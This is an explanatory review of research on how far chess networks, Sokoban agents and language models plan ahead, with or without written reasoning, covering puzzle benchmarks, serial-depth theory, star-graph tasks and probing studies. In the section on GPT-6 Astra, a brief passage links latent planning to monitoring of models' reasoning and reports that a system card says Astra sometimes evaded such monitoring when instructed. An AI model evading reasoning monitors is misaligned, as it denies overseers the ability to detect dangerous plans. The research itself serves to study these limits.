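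The image network found 62.5% of first moves with a single round of refining its picture, compared with 56.0% with its usual 20 rounds, although the extra rounds could in principle serve as a form of search. This is because the first round produces a blend of all the candidate moves, each marked more strongly the higher the probability the network assigns it. Further rounds settle on one candidate at random, in proportion to those probabilities. If the network assigns three moves accurate probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, choosing the strongest mark gives the right move 50% of the time, while the full process gives it 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, of the time. In versions of both networks trained on only one million puzzles, extra rounds lowered accuracy on easy and hard puzzles alike, whereas more search should raise it.

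The next table sorts the puzzles by the shallowest depth at which Stockfish picks the solution. Both networks use one round. The simple rule plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, and a check if there is no capture.

| Engine depth | Puzzles | Video network | Image network | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
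| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 23.6% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% | 37.9% | 18.9% |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% |

These networks do worse when the answer is not the engine's immediate choice, but their accuracy hardly changes from depth 2 to depth 30. The last row of the table has a margin of error of about eight points. A program that could search only a fixed amount would instead solve nearly everything up to some depth and very little beyond it. Much of the networks' drop in accuracy reflects general difficulty. Among puzzles that people find about equally hard, the video network solved those of depth 6 or more only 2.4 percentage points less often than the rest, and the image network 8.3 points less often.

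The most important result in the table may be that 7,748 puzzles, over three quarters of the total, have depth 1. Stockfish solved these using only a check of the captures and its trained evaluation of positions. They are not one-move puzzles, since at most 853 of them are mates in one and the simple rule solves fewer than half.

This also makes an overall puzzle score a poor measure of deep lookahead. A system that solved every depth-1 puzzle and no others would score 77%. About 84% of the first moves that the video network found came from depth-1 puzzles. Only 462 of the 10,000 puzzles needed a depth of 6 or more. To test deep lookahead, researchers would have to filter out the shallow puzzles.

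Unlike these depth labels, the length of a forced mate doesn't depend on an engine's judgment:

| Puzzle ends in | Puzzles | Video network | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 853 | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Mate in two | 944 | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| Mate in three | 313 | 76.7% | 69.6% |
| Mate in four or more | 90 | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| No mate | 7,800 | 57.5% | 56.4% |

Accuracy fell gradually as mates got longer, but even the longest mates were easier for the networks than puzzles where the goal is to win material or some other advantage. This may be because mating attacks usually consist of checks, and there are few checks to choose from.

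Accuracy falls much more steeply as puzzles get longer if a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right. The video network then solves 92.2% of puzzles that need one move from the solver, 49.4% of those that need two, 25.8% of those that need three and 12.3% of those that need four or more. Its accuracy on the first move is nearly the same in the last two groups (57.4% and 57.1%), so the drop from 25.8% to 12.3% comes from later moves, each of which is another chance to go wrong, rather than from a harder first move.

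Results are mixed in other puzzles where depth can be measured exactly. In Connect Four, the image network preserved a winning position 81.5% of the time when the win was at most three moves away, and 72.5% when it was twelve or more. It did much worse in a puzzle about placing queens on a board so that none attacks another. Razlighi and colleagues gave it boards with two candidate squares for the next queen, one of which led to a dead end immediately or after one or two more queens. They also used the mirror image of every board, so that any fixed preference would score 50%. A network trained to place only the next queen scored 71.7%, 62.3% and 48.5%, so it did no better than guessing when the dead end was two queens away. The flat curve in chess may therefore be due in large part to visible clues, such as an exposed king, that point to the right move however long the combination is.

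### Copying, mirrored boards and one-piece changes

To test whether the networks were recalling puzzles from training, Razlighi and colleagues compared them with two programs that copy moves from training positions. The first plays the move from the training position that differs from the test position on the fewest squares. The second plays the most common move among the 16 nearest training positions. Over all the puzzles, the first program found 18.6% of the answers and the second found 27.0%. On puzzles where even the nearest training position differed on at least 13 of the 64 squares, the first fell to 8.7% and the second to 16.8%, while the image network still found 56.6%. Simple copying therefore cannot explain the image network's results.

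The researchers also transformed 2,000 puzzles in ways that should not affect their difficulty. Swapping the colours and turning the board upside down changed the networks' accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Mirroring the board from left to right lowered it by 0.5 to 2.9 points. This control is less informative than it looks, because the copying programs also did about as well after the colour swap. Mirroring lowered their accuracy more than the networks', by 4.3 points for the nearest-position program, which was almost a quarter of its score.

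In the strongest control, the researchers removed one piece or moved it to an empty neighbouring square, without touching the squares involved in the original answer. They then used Stockfish to sort the altered boards into those where the original move was still clearly best and those where a different move was. A system that chooses moves by recognizing the general look of a position should repeat the original move in both cases.

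| | Video network | Image network | Nearest position | Most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its move when that move is still best | 95.8% | 94.7% | 36.2% | 56.5% |
| Keeps its move when another is now best | 37.0% | 35.9% | 32.1% | 48.1% |
| Finds the new best move | 45.5% | 43.6% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

The networks respond to what the change does. In one puzzle, the image network sacrificed a rook to force mate in three. When the researchers added a white bishop that guarded a square next to the black king, the network switched to a queen move that mates at once. But both networks kept their old move on more than a third of the boards where the best move changed, and they found the new best move on less than half.

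Changing one piece can also reveal differences between systems with the same puzzle score. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on one million puzzles in text form, and a version of the image network on the same number of puzzles. With the image network steered away from losing moves, both found the correct first move in 40.9% of puzzles. When the change made a different move best, the language model kept its old move 65.6% of the time and found the new best move 18.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% and 29.5% for the image network. The language model apparently relied more than the image network on the familiar look of a position.

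Passing this test does not prove lookahead, because a heuristic that carefully tracks which pieces guard which squares would also respond to the changes. The altered puzzles may also be easier than the originals, as in the bishop example, where the new answer is a mate in one. A stricter version would use only changes that keep the solution the same length.

### Language models on chess puzzles

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 900 Lichess puzzles, with 100 at each of four difficulty levels and 25 for each of 20 tactical themes. The prompt listed every piece and every legal move, which made the board easier to read. Only the first move counted. Most of the models date from 2025, and C1-4B is a small model the researchers trained themselves.

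| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | Average over themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% | 78.2% |
| C1-4B | 65% | 39% | 39% | 22% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 11% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11% | 10% | 14% | 16% | 16.0% |

The leading models did much worse on harder puzzles, but difficulty here means how hard people find a puzzle, which is different from how many moves of lookahead it needs. The scores by theme don't suggest that lookahead was the main obstacle. GPT-5 found 96% of first moves in both mates in one and mates in two, and 92% in sacrifices. It did worst, at 68%, on puzzles about trapping a piece and on defensive moves, where a solver may have no check or capture to try first. C1-4B found only one of the 25 moves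 that trap a piece. Each theme has 25 puzzles, so one puzzle accounts for four percentage points and only large differences are informative.

Tang and colleagues argue that finding the first move requires reasoning about future positions and the opponent's replies, so they treat first-move accuracy as a proxy for the quality of that reasoning. Their training of C1-4B gives a reason to doubt this proxy. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the solution to each puzzle and told it to write an explanation as if it were discovering the answer. C1-4B learned from these explanations, and then from rewards that depended only on its final move. It can therefore write text that looks like lookahead even if it doesn't use that text to choose the move.

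A much smaller network did at least as well without writing any reasoning. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model called KinGPT on about 13 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with its best move. KinGPT found the correct first move in 70.3% of puzzles across the same 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, which has about 160 times as many parameters. The two models attempted different random samples, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling. On 300 puzzles with mate in one, two or three moves, KinGPT solved about 75% completely, while ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter language model with extensive chess training, solved about 16%.

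Two further results suggest that such skills can be brittle. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling it how many moves away the checkmate was raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Ethan Tang's puzzles, the same hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A version of KinGPT trained only on games between chess engines found about 2% of the best moves, but this result is hard to interpret. That version had seen fewer than 55,000 positions and produced a legal move only 28% of the time, so it may not have learned even how the pieces move.

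Ethan Tang concludes that pattern matching explains most of the impressive scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a model can score high on puzzles without being large or writing out its reasoning. They don't rule out latent planning in KinGPT, since even a small transformer could do some. Tang did not test GPT-5, so the results also don't show how it finds its moves. GPT-5 wrote an average of about 12,000 tokens per puzzle, enough to examine many lines of play, while C1-4B wrote 178.

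### Asking for the continuation

A player can often find the first move of a long combination without seeing the rest. Knowing that the position is a puzzle tells the player that a strong move exists and may well be surprising. In Razlighi and colleagues' test, the simple rule of playing a mate, capture or check finds 38.0% of first moves, and 26.8% in puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices. An experienced player can also try a familiar sacrifice and work out the details after the opponent replies.

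One remedy is to require the whole solution, which researchers do in two ways. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts a puzzle as solved only if a language model gets every move right, as do Ruoss and colleagues and the *KinGPT* experiments on mates. In these tests, the system sees the new board before each of its moves, so it can treat a four-move combination as four separate puzzles, the last of which is often a mate in one. The stricter method requires the system to write down the whole line, including the opponent's replies, before it sees any new board.

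Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen used the stricter method in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). They asked each model for its best move and the line of play it predicted would follow. Stockfish checked every move in that line. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points compared with the best move. The test used 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. The columns headed "clean line" give the share of lines without a mistake by either side.

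| Model | Puzzles: good first move | Puzzles: clean line | Games: good first move | Games: clean line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |

QUEEN, Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, combines a small language model with Leela's network. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by nine points on the first move in puzzles but by only two on the whole line, and chance could explain the two-point gap. When QUEEN found a good first move, it continued without a mistake in about 75% of puzzles, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol. So QUEEN is better at choosing a move than at showing why it works. This comparison is slightly unfair to QUEEN, because the extra first moves it found probably came from harder puzzles,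 where the continuation is harder too.

The way Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN helps explain this. QUEEN reads positions through Leela's network, which plays very strongly without search. When they left that network out of an early version, the share of good first moves fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. Losing track of the pieces is a less likely reason for the faulty lines. QUEEN named the pieces on given squares after a supplied sequence of up to eight moves with 99.97% accuracy, even before it was trained to write explanations.

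The measure is also fairly lenient, since a player who misses a forced mate but keeps a crushing advantage has made no mistake under this definition. Longer lines also offer more chances to go wrong, so a model could improve its score by stopping early. A fairer comparison would fix the length of the line or require it to continue until the advantage is clear.

A test that shows each new position overstates how well Razlighi and colleagues' video network works out a sequence of moves in advance. In 1,411 puzzles, the network drew the right first move and the right reply, then drew a further move of its own, which was correct 41.2% of the time. When the researchers showed it the actual board after the same two moves and asked again, it was correct 52.5% of the time.

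A system can produce a correct line without having used it to choose the first move. To test for this, Razlighi and colleagues replaced the opponent's reply in the middle of the video with either the best answer to the network's move or a weak one. The first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The network evidently chose its move and drew the continuation without checking one against the other. Similarly, the language models playing four-in-a-row made little use of their own deeper analysis. Training the network to draw continuations still raised its first-move accuracy from 33.7% to 41.7% with one million puzzles. But the gain was largest on puzzles with only one move to find, so it probably did not come mainly from deeper lookahead.

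The network also generated opponent replies that were too favorable to its own side. The generated reply was the opponent's best one in 51.4% of puzzles after a correct first move, but in only 28.6% after a wrong one. After a wrong first move, the generated reply left the network's side with a chance of winning 35.9 points higher than the best reply would have. A player who was really searching would instead look for the reply that refutes the mistake.

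Grading answers to unexpected defences would test for this weakness, because matching the recorded moves would no longer be enough. A recorded solution usually contains one defence, but a forced win has to work against all of them. If the opponent has three legal replies at each turn, a mate in four contains 27 lines, and an ordinary puzzle checks just one. A tester could pick a defence outside the recorded solution, preferably one that makes the obvious next move fail, and use an engine to judge whether the answer still wins.

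This kind of test also measures different things depending on when the system sees the defence. If it sees the new board before answering, a network that evaluates positions very well can reply correctly without having foreseen anything, so the test mainly detects systems that have memorized the usual line. If the system must give its replies to several defences before making its first move, it has to work out what each defence leads to. That is much closer to what chess players mean by lookahead, although a system could still choose its first move by recognition and work out its replies afterwards.

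## How far models plan without writing out their reasoning

A language model or chess network that must answer immediately can plan only in its internal activations, and its number of layers limits how far ahead it can plan. Researchers measure this latent planning with graph puzzles designed so that heuristics fail. On the simplest puzzles, language models released up to early 2026 planned three to nine steps ahead, depending on the model and how it had learned the task.

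### Why one forward pass limits dependent steps

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at the same time, layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions. A result from layer 10 can reach layer 11, but it can't go back to layer 9. If each step of a long calculation needs the previous result, the network has to fit the steps into its layers in order, and it has the same number of layers for a hard puzzle as for an easy one.

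Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They break a network's arithmetic into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path from the input text to the next token. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add both pairs at once and then add the results. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most

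11,322 + 20·log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, and the total at the model's maximum length is 11,662. A single useful step of reasoning may take hundreds of these operations, so nobody can convert the total into a number of moves.

Theorists have also proved a more general result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one forward pass (explained in Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*). These are the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however large the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the size of the input, since an exponentially large circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

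A chain of thought removes this limit because the model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text.

Other kinds of repetition don't necessarily help. Razlighi and colleagues' chess network, for example, is a diffusion model, which refines a picture over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that such a model stays within TC⁰, even with unlimited rounds, if the network inside it is in that class. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the answer does not grow with the problem. This result is consistent with the finding that extra rounds did not improve the network's chess.

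Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if extra processors can't speed it up much. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that may take as much work in total. Extra processors can fill in the easy ones at the same time, but each square in the hard one may depend on another. A more formal example is finding the final output of a large network of logic gates in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier ones. They hypothesize that many problems in reasoning, decision making and physical simulation are inherently serial, so AI systems will need longer chains of computation to solve them. They cite results on mathematics tests in which long chains of thought beat majority votes among shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total.

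The argument depends on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems with efficient solutions can't be split up among processors. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows, and ordinary cases may have shortcuts. For problems as hard as Sokoban, Liu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than having to do the steps in order. The theory therefore can't predict the depth at which a given model will fail on a given puzzle.

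### The star-graph task

A star graph has several branches of equal length that leave one central node. The model receives the centre, a target at the end of one branch and a list of connections, and must name the first step towards the target. Here is an example with three branches of three nodes each:

```
      ┌── 2 ── 9 ── 4
7 ────┼── 5 ── 1 ── 8  (target)
      └── 3 ── 6 ── 0
```

The model gets the connections in random order rather than the drawing. The list might be 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–2, 6–0, 5–1, 2–9, 7–5 and 3–6, with 7 as the start and 8 as the target. The correct answer is 5.

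Local cues don't help here, because nodes 2, 5 and 3 have two connections each, their branches are equally long, and the numbers are random. Looking two moves ahead doesn't help either, because it leads to 9, 1 and 6, none of which is the target. To beat one-in-three odds, a model has to link the whole branch from 7 to 8, or follow a wrong branch to its end and rule it out. If the model writes nothing before its answer, accuracy above chance is good evidence of latent planning over the full length of a branch.

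The task has an easier solution from the other end, though. The target, 8, connects only to 1, which connects to 5, which connects to the centre. Nothing on this route requires a choice. A model that works backwards carries out a chain of lookups without comparing alternatives, so the star graph measures how many dependent steps a model can manage, and says less about search. (Bohnet and colleagues also used star-shaped graphs, but as a disguise for Blocksworld, and their model could write out its reasoning.)

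### A shortcut from next-token training

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task to show that ordinary training can fail to teach planning. They asked models for the whole path, which is 7, 5, 1, 8 in the example. In standard training, a model predicts each token of an answer with access to all the correct tokens before it. Once it has the 5, it can find the 1 by looking up 5's other connection, and then find the 8 in the same way, without using the target to plan.

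The researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Models learn the cheat quickly, and after that they can learn the real solution only from the first step. This is difficult because the model gets credit only if every part of its method is right. Suppose each of five lookups could use any of ten simple operations, and only one of the ten works. There are 100,000 possible combinations, and getting four of the five lookups right may bring no improvement.

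Researchers trained three models on 200,000 examples each: a small transformer, a version of GPT-2 that had already learned from ordinary text, and a different type of network called Mamba. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they guessed the first step, so with five branches they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern during training, with accuracy on the first step staying at chance while the model learned the rest.

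Errors that build up over a long answer can't explain this failure, because the model goes wrong at the first decision. The networks were also capable of learning the task, since even models trained from scratch learned it when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer to begin at the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path during training, which makes the cheat impossible. The models then failed to learn most graphs, but they succeeded on some of the easier ones, where they learned the steps nearest the target first.

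### Training on a mixture of depths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from a transformer with only six layers. The model had to predict only the next step, so there was no later part of the path to copy. The graphs had up to 41 nodes and more varied shapes than a star. The paper defines required depth as the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter, because a model that has followed every wrong path to its end can find the right one by elimination.

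The mix of training examples made a large difference. Random graphs usually require a depth of only one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly even at depth five. A model trained on equal numbers of graphs at every depth up to 20 was nearly perfect at all of those depths. A model trained only on depths up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

Six layers can cover 20 steps because each layer can extend the search by more than one step. Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention links to find which ones affected the answer, and reconstructed the calculation from those. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges some of these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 is reachable from 3, one merge shows that 5 is reachable from 1. Each merge can double the range of the sets, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.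 Five merges could therefore cover 20 steps, although the trained network merged less efficiently than that.

Path-finding allows this shortcut because a network can join two known stretches of a route without knowing what comes before them. In a chain of logic gates, each gate's output depends on inputs the network hasn't yet computed, so the shortcut doesn't work. The number of layers therefore doesn't simply limit how many moves ahead a network can look, and the limit may differ greatly between puzzles.

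The network became much harder to train as graphs grew. With eight layers, almost no training runs succeeded on the largest graphs. On graphs of a fixed size, larger networks needed about as many examples as small ones. Writing out a search step by step made the task easier to learn but didn't solve the problem of larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues infer that scale alone won't produce robust search. This is tentative, because all their networks were tiny compared with language models, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

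### Discovering a strategy and executing it

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) explains the contrast between these results by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. A model that trains on short branches can learn a procedure and repeat it more times on longer ones. The researchers removed this help by training each model on star graphs of a single depth, with only the first step as the answer. Depth is the number of nodes on each branch, so the example above has a depth of three. The researchers left out depth two, where the answer is the target's neighbour.

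They trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned (further trained) several existing language models on the task. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so they tested that model both with instructions alone and with three solved examples in the prompt. They also turned off its written reasoning.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth with accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
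| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer succeeded at depth three, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure. Their detailed results for the first step come from branches of at least four nodes, and the small transformer also failed at that depth, so the findings may be consistent. Increasing its layers from eight to as many as 32, or making it wider, did not help.

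A model usually learned first to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. Then it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs and never improved on new ones. We would expect such a sudden jump if training gives no credit for a partly correct strategy.

#### How the capacity measure works

Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

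skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. A skill of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They credited a model with planning at a given depth if its skill was significantly above zero for at least one of these branch counts.

This standard is lenient. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model passes with 26 correct answers, while guessing would be expected to give ten. The leniency makes little difference for the fine-tuned models, whose scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. It matters more for GPT-5.4 with examples, which was credited with a depth of seven although its average skill had already fallen to 0.63 at depth six. Seven is therefore the greatest depth at which its planning was detectable, and the model is reliable only at smaller depths.

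The standard can also be too strict, because a model has to pass separately at each number of branches and the researchers allowed only a one-in-100,000 chance of a false positive. With instructions alone, GPT-5.4 failed at depth six by this standard. But its published scores amount to about 207 correct answers in 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the model's limit without examples was at least six.

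Depth alone doesn't explain the fine-tuning results, which also vary irregularly with the number of branches. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but did no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches but not those with four. Luck in training is a likely cause, since Saparov and colleagues found large differences between training runs that varied only in their random starting point. More runs might have produced a success at depth six. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on only 100 examples, and Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise its limit, though they doubt that data alone would be enough.

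Greater depth was a much bigger obstacle than a larger graph. Fine-tuned GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes). The first kind would have been harder for a search that followed one branch after another. The result fits a model that works backwards from the target, although a network that followed all the branches in parallel could also produce it. In the small transformer, attention to the target's branch was well above average when it solved graphs with three or more branches. In the clearest cases, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the centre. This pattern also suggests that the transformer works backwards, but the researchers didn't alter the attention to test whether the answer depended on it.

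#### Longer branches than in training

The strongest evidence that models can carry out longer strategies than they can discover comes from testing fine-tuned models at depths they had not trained on. Qwen3-32B, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight. For GPT-4o, the abstract gives a limit of eight, but the detailed results imply nine. Yet the same models learned nothing when trained directly on depth six. Training at depth five had presumably taught them the step they needed to repeat at greater depths.

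Execution also had a limit, since skill declined as the branches grew beyond the training depth. Many wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the centre, including 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model found the right branch but couldn't complete all the steps. But because it had trained only at depth three, it may have learned to go back a fixed number of steps instead of continuing until it reached the centre. Either way, these answers get no credit in the skill score, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model didn't plan.

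The task was easy for models trained to write out their reasoning by listing each node on the way back from the target. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, though it failed on some with many branches.

The researchers then tried to train the small transformer to carry out its written steps internally. They trained it to write the full route, then removed one node at a time from the beginning until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, it could then plan six steps without writing anything, twice as many as it had learned to plan by itself. With three or more branches, it still couldn't plan more than three steps. This suggests that on the simplest graphs the model was originally limited because it failed to discover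 the strategy, while on wider graphs it may also have lacked the capacity to carry it out.

How far these limits apply to ordinary language models is debatable. Xu and colleagues argue that other kinds of latent planning should be no easier to discover, because star graphs are the simplest possible case, with every additional step repeating the same lookup. But training on a single depth makes the task unusually hard. Language models learn from text that contains easy and hard problems of many kinds, which is closer to the mixture that let a six-layer network reach depth 20. GPT-5.4 learned from such text and still failed at depth eight when given three examples. Chess networks, which also train on positions of every difficulty, can show several moves of lookahead in a single pass.

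### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is far better than earlier models at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives its scores on 37 sets of questions, most of which require an immediate short answer. On chains of up to ten lookups, Astra got all 1,000 questions right, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Scores rose from 37% to 70% on the Tower of London and from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

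The ten-step lookups are the best evidence of a longer latent chain. They don't show that Astra would reach depth ten on star graphs, where a model also has to work out that it should start from the target. The chess and Tower of London scores are harder to interpret because better heuristics could raise both.

Some of Astra's ability may come from parallel calculation. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The network processes these extra tokens in parallel, so they allow more calculation but add hardly any steps that must happen in sequence.

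The same researchers estimate that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5 was three minutes. The new estimate is very rough because Astra solved nearly everything in ten of the 37 sets of tasks. To compensate, they added ten imaginary sets, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate for short-answer questions was 2.5 hours.

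How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many dependent steps it has. Subramani tested Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of which chain several facts, and found that Astra failed some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. In one group of questions, the model must start from a city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each row of the table replaces something in the previous question with a description, which adds a step.

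| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop probably comes more from the extra step than from a gap in knowledge. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol when some facts are fairly rare. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each question, and a model may sometimes skip a step by associating the first clue directly with a later one. But the questions were newly written, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

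It is unclear why Astra improved so much. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, says the news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal activations through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Raschka points out that adding more ordinary layers could also account for that.

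*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that the serial depth between written tokens in a standard transformer is proportional to the number of layers. Running every layer twice should therefore roughly double it. Subramani suggests that this looping may help with chains of facts more than the doubling implies. If the model needs a fact that early layers retrieve, but only after completing a later step, an ordinary network has already passed those layers, whereas a looped one can use them again.

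If models can't make long plans without writing them out, people can look for dangerous plans by reading the models' reasoning. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded such monitoring when told to.

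## Game-playing networks examined from the inside

Star-graph tests measure how far a network can plan without writing anything down, but they rely only on its answers. Researchers can also look for the plan in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Sokoban and chess networks suit this work because many of them keep separate activations for each board square.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it works much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, the trained network holds that information, though it may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different positions and copy the activations at one place from one run into the other. If the choice of move changes, the network was using something stored at that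 place. In ablation, researchers set part of the network to zero to see whether the network needs it. Because removing almost any part can do some damage, they compare the result with ablating other parts.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a search program or a model of the game. They judged planning by the networks' behavior, measuring how well a network solved new levels, how little data it needed and whether it benefited from extra thinking time.

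The best network is recurrent. It keeps some of its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a plan that it began several moves earlier instead of starting again at every move, as an ordinary network does. It runs its three main layers three times per move, which gives each move nine layers of sequential computation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and at most eight by eight squares of floor. It had only 1.29 million parameters but solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. Before letting it play a level, the researchers then showed it the opening position several times and ignored the moves it chose. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate on the harder set by 4.7%. The rate fell slightly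 beyond 16 steps.

The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the network solved only with six thinking steps, without those steps it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. Search should benefit from extra time in this way, but so would a heuristic that takes several rounds of computation to finish. The extra time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, expands on the same level, so if the network searches, it does so differently from A*.

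The network also learned during training to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Most of these cycles begin within the first five moves, and six thinking steps eliminate about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still, standing still replaced many of the cycles. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a shorter account of the experiments, adds that a network with time to think often finds the solution while it waits and then carries it out immediately.

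### Reading and changing the network's plans

These results suggest planning but don't show a plan inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a similar network. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for its square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

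Together, the answers form a map of arrows that usually connect each box to a target. Bush and colleagues watched the routes on these maps grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of its later actions.

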